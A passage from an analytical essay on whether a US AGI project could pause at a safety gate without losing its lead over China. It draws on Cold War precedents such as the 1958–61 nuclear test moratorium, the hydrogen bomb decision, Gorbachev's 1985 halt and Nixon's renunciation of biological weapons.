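Amodei's extra year or two is also longer than the measured lead, at least if the project halts for all of it. Against a rival moving at 0.8 times the leader's former pace, a one-year halt needs a lead of 9.6 months and a two-year halt needs 19.2 months. The higher estimates of the lead would be enough for a one-year halt, but none of the measurements would be enough for two years, though Trump's upper figure would.

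Lifland thinks even two years would be much too short. His group holds that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

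Lifland and his group still want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. On this view the lead is too short for the safety work but may allow several months of negotiation.

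Parrack is more optimistic, because a country that lost its lead in models would still have its computing power. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power run from about nine to one, in Parrack's analysis, to 16 to one in IFP's, which covers only the leading companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at about ten to one and treats it as separate from the much smaller lead in models. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally capable AI. If so, a leader that used up a six-month lead during a halt could regain it in under seven months after restarting, because it would gain about 0.9 months on its rival each month.

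The leader could even divert some of its computing power to safety work. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, then diverting half of the leader's computing power would shorten its lead by a little over three months.

Parrack's estimate compares single companies, so it would change if China pooled its computing power. A state AGI project would let the United States do the same. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Chinese companies have learned to get more out of limited computing power, though ChinaTalk replies that such discoveries also spread to American companies. The months in which the two sides would be level are a more serious problem, because Tan's model suggests that states have the strongest incentive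 to deploy unsafe systems in a close race near the end. Even if a leader eventually regained its lead, it might have been without one during the most dangerous part of the race.

### Leaders often misjudge the gap

A leading project can base a halt only on the lead it thinks it has. The Manhattan Project's leaders overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. When an American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe, it found that German scientists had not come close to building one. Discovering this large lead made a halt possible, but it didn't make anyone in charge want one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that the Germans had given up, but the project went on.

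In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on it. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet force was much smaller than forecast and that the United States was ahead.

Both errors exaggerated the rival's strength, which encourages a leader to keep going even when its lead is long enough to let it stop. Such errors are harder to correct for AI. Satellites can photograph missile sites and data centres, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good its models are. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they consider existing assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong.

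A halt would be dangerous if the leader overestimated its lead. If it believed it was six months ahead but was only three, and the rival continued at 0.8 of its former pace, a three-month halt would leave it just over half a month ahead. The rival would draw level after 3.75 months. A cautious leader would have to plan for the low end of its estimates. If those ranged from three to nine months, it could be confident only of a halt shorter than 3.75 months, although the midpoint would allow for 7.5.

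The leader also has to choose when to halt, since halting too early may use up months of its lead that it needs later. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges democracies not to squander their advantage in computing power. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the idea that the next two years will decide the contest, and notes that Amodei previously expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. Safety gates help with timing because they tie the halt to what a model can do rather than to a forecast date.

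### Does pursuing a lead speed the rival up?

A bigger lead may not allow a longer halt if the rival responds by moving faster. Suppose the United States widened its lead from six months to nine, but alarmed China so much that its pace rose from 0.8 to 1.2 times the leader's former pace. The United States could then halt for 9/1.2 = 7.5 months before China caught up, the same as before (6/0.8 = 7.5), and both countries would be closer to the dangerous systems.

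There is some reason to expect China to react. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. If that is right, today's measurements were taken while China was not yet trying its hardest. Bauschard warns that to China an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window". He cites an FP Analytics report suggesting that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

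Some Chinese researchers already feel this pressure. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he slowed down. He also compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found the reaction on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. This shows how some engineers feel, but not that the Chinese government has sped up, or that American policy would be the cause if it did.

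China is also short of chips, and controls that keep it short reduce its pace even if fear makes its leaders want to go faster. If the controls cut that pace from 0.8 to 0.6, a six-month lead would last ten months instead of 7.5. The measures Amodei proposes could therefore lengthen or shorten the time America could halt, depending on whether they slow China more than they provoke it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

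The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to the same question. In Subversion, one of the model's four situations, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. This situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply falls. That is compatible with Tan's finding that a worse catastrophe does not slow a race already under way, because once the leader has stopped, the laggard can no longer assume that the catastrophe will come whatever it does, and so has more reason to care how bad it would be. The New Indian Express concludes that Amodei's essay should have given more space to sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing, which got one sentence, and less to chips, which got three paragraphs.

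## What happened to the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons from early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, although they never agreed on how to verify this. The moratorium (a suspension that a state declares, often without a treaty) ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing, with 45 tests in 65 days. Many American officials came to remember the moratorium as a case of Subversion, in which the leader stops and the laggard uses the time to catch up.

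### How the halt began

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified American documents. In 1954 an American bomb called Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons (million tons of TNT), almost twice what its testers had expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout became a political issue around the world. President Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt, and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, wanted to go on testing to stay ahead of the Soviets.

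Eisenhower's scientific advisers gave him a reason to think the United States could stop testing without falling behind. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon. A halt by both sides would tend to preserve that lead.

On 31 March, four days after the panel's report, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. It had just finished a large series of tests, so it gave up little at first by stopping, and the announcement put great political pressure on the United States, which was still testing. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to hold a conference of scientific experts in Geneva that summer. The experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric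 explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop US testing for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the halt a year at a time, provided an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

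All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. Khrushchev had accepted the date for talks but not the moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a US Department of Energy history. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 20 September with two very large explosions, ending a unilateral halt of less than six months.

The Soviet Union also went on testing for a few days after the Americans and British had stopped. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (7 November 1958), Eisenhower said that this relieved the United States of any obligation to suspend its tests, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet tests had already ended by then. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in about a week.

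### The dispute over verification

Atmospheric tests are easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris. An underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the two were often indistinguishable on 1950s seismographs. The United States therefore insisted on inspections. Alexander Akalovsky, a member of its delegation, explained in an interview for ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats, that a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" would entitle one country to send a team to the spot.

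The Soviet Union regarded such teams as spies and at first demanded an effective veto over their visits. The suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower did see inspection as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev also wanted to hide Soviet weakness, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A state that is behind in AI might object to inspection for the same reason, even if it was keeping its promise to stop.

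In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. They based this on data from American underground tests the previous autumn. The Soviets called the new data a diversion and challenged the figures. They were right about the figures, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years, and in the meantime the mistake led American negotiators to ask for more inspections than they needed.

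Opponents of a ban also argued that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity, so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock. Albert Latter of RAND worked out the theory. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower that a cavity might reduce the signal by a factor of 200, which would make a 100-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton. Using the mistaken earthquake figures, he estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year of that strength. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

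The cavity would have been very hard to dig. Robert Bacher, a scientist who reviewed the theory for the government, calculated that a ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a cube 100 metres on each side. But he couldn't fault the theory. In the technical talks at the end of 1959, Soviet scientists accepted it in private while denying it in public.

On 11 February 1960, at *The President's News Conference* (1960), Eisenhower proposed banning only the tests that each side could already monitor. The ban would cover underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold on condition that both sides also refrained from smaller tests while they studied detection together, and Eisenhower agreed to do so for one year. The leaders were to settle the length of that moratorium and the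 number of inspections at a Paris summit in May. But on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and any chance of an agreement in Paris was lost.

The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow each year.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | no constructive reply, in Washington's view |
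| Late 1961 | inspections still required | none |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

The figure of 20 inspections was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the threshold, so the Americans must have expected about 100 of them a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test site, a state that secretly held five tests that produced such tremors in a year would have about a two-in-three chance of being caught with 20 inspections (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). With three inspections, the chance would be about one in seven (1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.14). Good intelligence about where to look would improve these odds, but Harold Brown, the American delegation's scientific adviser, thought an inspection team had very little chance of finding anything.

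Christian Herter, who became Secretary of State in 1959, would have accepted an "imperfect" verification system as long as it made cheating risky, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. By early 1963 President Kennedy was privately ready to accept five inspections, but James Goodby, who worked on the talks, told ADST that most of the Americans involved doubted the Senate would ratify a treaty that allowed only three.

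### What the two sides did during the halt

The promises behind the moratorium weakened as the talks dragged on. Near the end of the first year, Eisenhower sided with the State Department and extended the halt to 31 December 1959, TIME reported. The Soviet Union then said it would not resume testing until another country did.

The extension set off a public argument over whether to resume testing. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, wanted to resume tests underground, saying the United States could not "afford to fall behind", according to TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a Democrat, wanted another year's halt. The Defense Department also pressed to resume testing, but Vice President Nixon told officials in December that new tests would be awkward with a summit and a presidential trip to Russia approaching.

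Eisenhower tried to satisfy both sides in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), which declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. Khrushchev pledged on 3 January 1960 that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The moratorium depended on these two promises for the next 20 months.

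France had made no such promise. The UN General Assembly called on it to abandon a planned test in the Sahara, but the United States voted against the resolution, according to a *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959). By 1961 France had become the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon. Since France was a Western nation, its testing arguably released Khrushchev from his pledge. An AI halt agreed between two states would have the same weakness if a third had a serious project.

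Eisenhower also said in his statement that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experimentation". Two weeks later, Los Alamos, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, began a secret series of very small nuclear experiments, which Thorn and Westervelt (1987) describe in *Hydronuclear Experiments*. The laboratory's scientists had found in June 1959 that some weapons might not be "one-point safe". In a weapon that is not one-point safe, an accident that sets off the ordinary explosive at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. The finding put the safety of four weapon systems in doubt, and the government halted production of some weapons.

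The moratorium ruled out the obvious remedy, which was to redesign the weapons and test them, so the scientists fired weapon assemblies containing too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. They then added slightly more for each firing until they could detect the beginnings of a chain reaction. Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment would release more energy than a pound of high explosive, and his officials ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 of them, 50 to 100 feet underground in the early series. The largest released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of explosive, and most released far less.

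Thorn and Westervelt say the results made it possible to fix one weapon with a safer design that Los Alamos had fully tested before the moratorium. Another weapon had to wait until testing resumed, because nobody knew whether its safer version would work. An AI project could face the same difficulty during a halt if its researchers needed to train a new model to show that a safety method worked.

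The experiments probably gave the United States no military advantage, and Herbert Scoville, a knowledgeable opponent of nuclear testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests. But the Soviet Union had no way to check this, and hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme for more than a decade. In August 1961, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC, recommended raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, about 2,000 times the original. Kennedy wrote "we should consider that" in *Memorandum from President Kennedy to Bundy, August 7* (1961). A halt to scaling would need a similar limit on small training runs, and researchers with urgent safety questions would have good reasons to ask for a higher one.

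American readiness for full-scale tests declined. Much of Los Alamos's testing staff had moved to other work within a year, and the government dismantled most of what it needed for tests in Nevada and the Pacific. Soviet readiness declined much less, as the country's next test series showed.

Kennedy took office in January 1961 under strong pressure from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories to resume testing. When his national security adviser asked whether the Soviets were testing in secret, Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, replied that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck". In May, scientists and defence officials argued that the United States had to test because it didn't know what others would do. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent need to test and expected the country to keep some technological superiority for a while without doing so. Kennedy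 nevertheless told his National Security Council in early August, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon", and said that opinion at the United Nations was the problem. He had already decided to prepare for tests in 1962 or later.

### How the halt ended

The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded its first bomb the next day. American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost at once. Analysts guessed that its yield was about 150 kilotons, while Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 16, so detecting a test was much easier than measuring its yield.

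Of the 45 Soviet tests that autumn, 14 were larger than a megaton. The UN General Assembly urged Moscow to cancel the biggest, but the Soviets exploded it on 30 October. Burr and Montford put its yield at 50 megatons, although the foreword to Ogle's history gives 63.

On 3 September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. They asked for no inspections and were ready to rely on "existing means of detection", according to the *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (1961). Khrushchev refused on 9 September, the deadline for accepting.

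Kennedy had not waited for the answer. On 5 September, after the third Soviet test, he issued his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), promising that the tests would produce no fallout. "What choice did we have?" he later said to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN. "They had spit in our eye three times." He wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, so that nobody would doubt American power. But the test the AEC had ready on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The next day the Soviet Union carried out the eleventh test of its series, as a New Zealand newspaper in the Papers Past archive reported.

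The United States took much longer to resume atmospheric tests, which did not begin until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. It had to rebuild its Pacific test organisation, a task that the foreword to Ogle's history calls "technically agonizing" and very costly. The delay was also partly political, because Kennedy did not announce the series until March and then joined Macmillan in a last appeal to Moscow.

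The British were reluctant to resume testing. Macmillan replied to Kennedy's September order that he understood the decision, but that on atmospheric tests "we must surely go very carefully", according to the notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in London. Britain eventually let the United States use its Pacific site at Christmas Island, and tested its own weapons underground in Nevada. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds from British archives that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for this. The government cited a technical need to test, but its real purpose was to support the United States. Moore adds in *'So sophisticated and so barbarous'* that even the Aldermaston weapons laboratory worked to support a test ban.

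The American weapons laboratories pushed to end the moratorium, but on his findings the British ones seem not to have. This qualifies the common view, which Project Syndicate repeated on the 50th anniversary of the resumption of testing, that weapons establishments pushed hard to end it. Britain's case also suggests that an ally might abandon a halt it would prefer to keep, out of loyalty to a partner that has already abandoned it.

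### Why did the Soviet Union resume?

One explanation for the Soviet tests is the crisis over West Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening to end the Western powers' occupation rights. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. Some American officials thought Khrushchev wanted to intimidate the West with the tests. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, called Soviet military activity a reaction to Kennedy's military build-up.

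But Soviet preparations to resume testing had begun well before the Berlin Wall went up. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records that, soon after the tests resumed, an official named Dr. Scoville estimated that Soviet logistics had been under way since the spring, with a heavy build-up in the north from July. Berlin had been in dispute since at least early 1959, so the dispute may still have contributed to the original decision, but the events of August 1961 can at most explain its timing.

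Military need could explain the earlier start. Usatchev pointed out that the United States had tested many more weapons than the Soviet Union, over 100 compared with 70, and Burr and Montford put the American number closer to 200. American experts thought the Soviets wanted anti-missile weapons and warheads that used less nuclear material. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his own military. If Bethe was right that a halt would preserve an American lead, the Soviet Union had more to gain than the United States from resuming tests.

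Kennedy put more weight on deception, saying that the Soviet Union "prepared to test while we were at the table negotiating with them". Scoville believed that Soviet design work had continued vigorously since 1958. But American weapons research had continued too, as Eisenhower had said it would, and the moratorium did not forbid either side to prepare for tests. Soviet preparations in the spring of 1961 would look much the same whether Khrushchev had already decided to resume testing or only wanted the option.

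By then the Soviet Union had little reason to expect a treaty, because the two sides were still far apart on inspections a year after the Paris summit had failed. Some Western participants believed that Moscow had never wanted an effective ban, although it had accepted the threshold in 1960 and given up its demand for a veto. The Soviet Union most likely resumed testing because it had fallen behind during a halt that no longer seemed likely to lead to a treaty, and because the Berlin crisis made a display of strength more attractive. American officials were planning to resume for similar reasons, so the moratorium might not have lasted much longer even if Khrushchev had waited.

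### Was the halt a mistake?

Critics say the moratorium showed that stopping without verification is foolish. Kennedy said in 1961, "If they fool us twice, it is our fault," and in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) he ruled out another indefinite moratorium. The physicist John S. Foster Jr. repeated Kennedy's 1961 remark in his foreword to Ogle's history, written in 1985 while Washington was rejecting a new Soviet moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt warn that a nuclear-armed country "can get into serious trouble during a testing moratorium". The last two accounts come from within the American weapons programme and are not independent of each other, because Westervelt helped edit Ogle's book.

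The halt did less damage to the United States than these warnings suggest. The country lost some readiness and some work on weapon safety. But after the Soviet series, American and British experts still agreed that the United States was ahead overall, though they thought it could lose that advantage in two or three years without atmospheric tests of its own. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, advised Kennedy in 1962 that a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States.

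The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went almost three years without testing. The two superpowers then carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. That averages more than 50 a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with about 38 a year from 1953 to 1958, though the earlier figure counts only atmospheric tests. On these figures, the moratorium postponed tests without reducing their number.

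The stronger defence of the moratorium is that it led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. During the moratorium, the negotiators had learned which tests they could monitor without inspections. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban as early as April 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected an offer similar to the treaty in September 1961.

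However, Khrushchev rejected a draft of the treaty in August 1962 and changed his mind only after the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. Both sides had also completed large test series by then, which may have made it easier to stop. The moratorium probably influenced the treaty's content, but it doesn't explain why Khrushchev agreed to it. The treaty avoided the problem that had defeated the earlier talks, because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It also allowed the laboratories to continue testing underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included readiness to resume the banned tests.

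### How an AI halt would differ

A state that stopped at a safety gate while its rival continued would be in a harder position than Eisenhower was. His halt was mutual almost from the start. He kept to it despite Soviet tests in early November 1958, but warned that he would reconsider if they continued. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Kennedy ordered new US tests within five days. The Soviet Union's unilateral halt in March 1958 is a closer precedent, but it had just completed a test series and resumed testing within six months.

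Washington and Moscow could also detect most of each other's tests. The Soviet Union could secretly prepare to resume testing, but it could not hide a large atmospheric explosion. A training run inside a sealed data centre is more like a small underground test, because an outsider may see activity without knowing what it is. Small underground tests produced a physical signal that could be measured, yet the negotiators of 1958–61 still failed to agree on how to check for them.

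Nuclear testing also posed different dangers from AGI development. By 1958 nobody seriously expected a test to get out of control, as Compton had feared before the first one. Fallout harmed people, and Bravo had been far more powerful than expected, but each explosion ended by itself. A government that resumed testing could expect to come through the test unharmed and learn something useful. A state AGI project that resumed scaling before solving the safety problem that had made it halt could lose control of the new model. If its leaders believed that danger was real, they would have a reason to stay halted that Eisenhower and Khrushchev did not have.

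## Have states halted alone in other races?

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 was mutual almost from the start, so it is weak evidence of what a state does when its rival carries on. Four other cases are closer to a state halting alone. In 1949 American advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, but the president rejected their advice. NASA stopped flying astronauts in 1967, during the race to the Moon, the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1985 while the United States continued.

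### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. By early October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, was urging his colleagues to answer with a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which he called "the way to stay ahead". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel.

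The Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

Six of them wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. They hoped the American example would help limit war. They also argued that building a Super would not deter the Soviets from building one. If the Soviets ever used theirs, they argued, the United States could reply just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested inviting all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge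 could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could probably detect the test from a distance.

In the same report, the eight members asked for more atomic explosive and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so none of them was proposing a general slowdown. They were willing to give up the Super partly because they thought the United States could defend itself without it.

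Strauss disagreed. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that November, he accepted that the Super would be a weapon of mass destruction on a new scale, but said this had been just as true of the atomic bomb. He added that some of the same advisers had recommended fusion research in 1945.

According to a 1982 account in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, the five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. Truman then passed the question to a committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent one. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example, and Bundy finds that Oppenheimer and his allies never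 gave a solid reason to think Stalin would.

The three men took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When everybody nodded, he said that in that case "we have no choice". He secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

Truman had asked what the Soviets could do, but not how long the United States could safely wait. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later addressed that question by comparing the two countries' tests. Bundy reports York's conclusion that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still had time to build an equivalent weapon, protected in the meantime by its much larger atomic stockpile. Strauss believed that a country that waited would never have had time to catch up. Bundy accepts York's technical case, but thinks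 a president who had held back would have suffered terrible political damage when the Soviet test came.

The United States would also have lost less by waiting than it seemed, because nobody yet knew how to build the hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote for the government in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that the existing design would need enormous amounts of tritium, a scarce and expensive form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably die out anyway. A workable design came only in early 1951, when Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a way to compress the fuel. The spy Klaus Fuchs, whose confession helped bring about the all-out order in March, could have given the Soviets only the design that didn't work.

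Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two courses he was offered, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it alone, but objects that nobody offered Truman a third. Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, with both countries continuing their theoretical work and watching for each other's explosions. No record shows that anyone asked the two physicists to explain the idea further. Few people knew that a decision was pending, and those who did were not free to argue about it in public. Stalin might well have refused a ban, since Soviet accounts show no sign of hesitation about building the weapon.

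The idea came up again in 1952, when the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952) records that the panel made Oppenheimer its chairman, widened its terms of reference and asked for Bundy as its secretary. Bundy was therefore close to one side of the argument he later wrote about.

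The panel urged the government to put off the first hydrogen test. Bush made the case to Acheson in private, arguing that a ban could prevent the weapon only if it came before anyone had shown the weapon worked. Acheson believed the programme had too much momentum to stop, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. The United States exploded the device, called Mike, on 1 November 1952.

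Bush and Oppenheimer also feared that the Soviets would learn from Mike's fallout. Hirsch and Mathews argue that they were right, because the mixture of isotopes in the debris could show a competent laboratory that the fuel had been heavily compressed. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the debris could "definitely" have helped the Soviets, who tested a bomb of this type in 1955. British scientists did learn the secret from the debris of the Soviet test. Soviet weapon designers later denied learning it from Mike. If Bethe was right, the United States gave away part of its lead by going first, much as American companies do today when they release models that Chinese developers learn from.

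### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, after only a few months as leader. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it.

The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet halt. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before stopping, as it had before its halt in 1958. It also doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban, and said the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt.

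Gorbachev nevertheless extended the halt several times. After an American test in April 1986, his government announced that it no longer felt bound by the halt, but it did not test. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded later that month, and in May Gorbachev renewed the halt until August, then until the end of the year. In December his government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The Americans tested on 3 February and the Soviets on 26 February, ending a halt of almost 19 months.

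During the halt, the Soviet Union also let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan, which it had resisted for decades. Its Academy of Sciences agreed to this in May 1986 with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The first station was recording by July, and two more followed. The stations could detect much smaller explosions than distant instruments could. They also measured how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which would help anyone monitoring a future treaty to judge the size of a test.

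The stations weakened the claim that the Soviets would never accept monitoring on their own soil. They did not change the administration's policy, because its objection to a ban was only partly about verification. It wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union had stopped. A rival could likewise press on even if it fully believed that a state AGI project had halted.

Gorbachev got some of the political effect he wanted. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests, provided the Soviets also refrained. It dropped the measure before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik that October. The two governments began formal talks on testing in late 1987, but it is hard to say how much the halt contributed, because relations were improving for many other reasons.

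The halt deprived Soviet weapon designers of a year and a half of tests, but it did not put the country in much danger. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and no likely result of an American test in those months would have stopped it from retaliating. Gorbachev could be patient because the country would keep its deterrent even if it fell somewhat behind.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

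On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

Nixon's government had reviewed biological weapons earlier in 1969 and found little use for them. Germs act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and an army that releases them may infect its own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so an American programme risked showing poorer countries how to acquire a weapon that could threaten a superpower. Nixon also stood to gain politically from giving them up, at a time when the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism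 around the world.

The renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

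Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. In fact, the United States had stopped, announced the halt publicly and destroyed its stocks.

The American halt has nevertheless lasted for more than half a century. It continued after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which American officials suspected at the time was a sign of Soviet cheating, and after proof of the cheating emerged following the Soviet Union's collapse. The United States had no strong reason to resume, because it had never planned to rely on these weapons. But the Soviet deception left it for years with a poor idea of the threat it needed to defend against.

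### The Apollo fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad and killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, so materials in it burned fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure from the fire held it shut.

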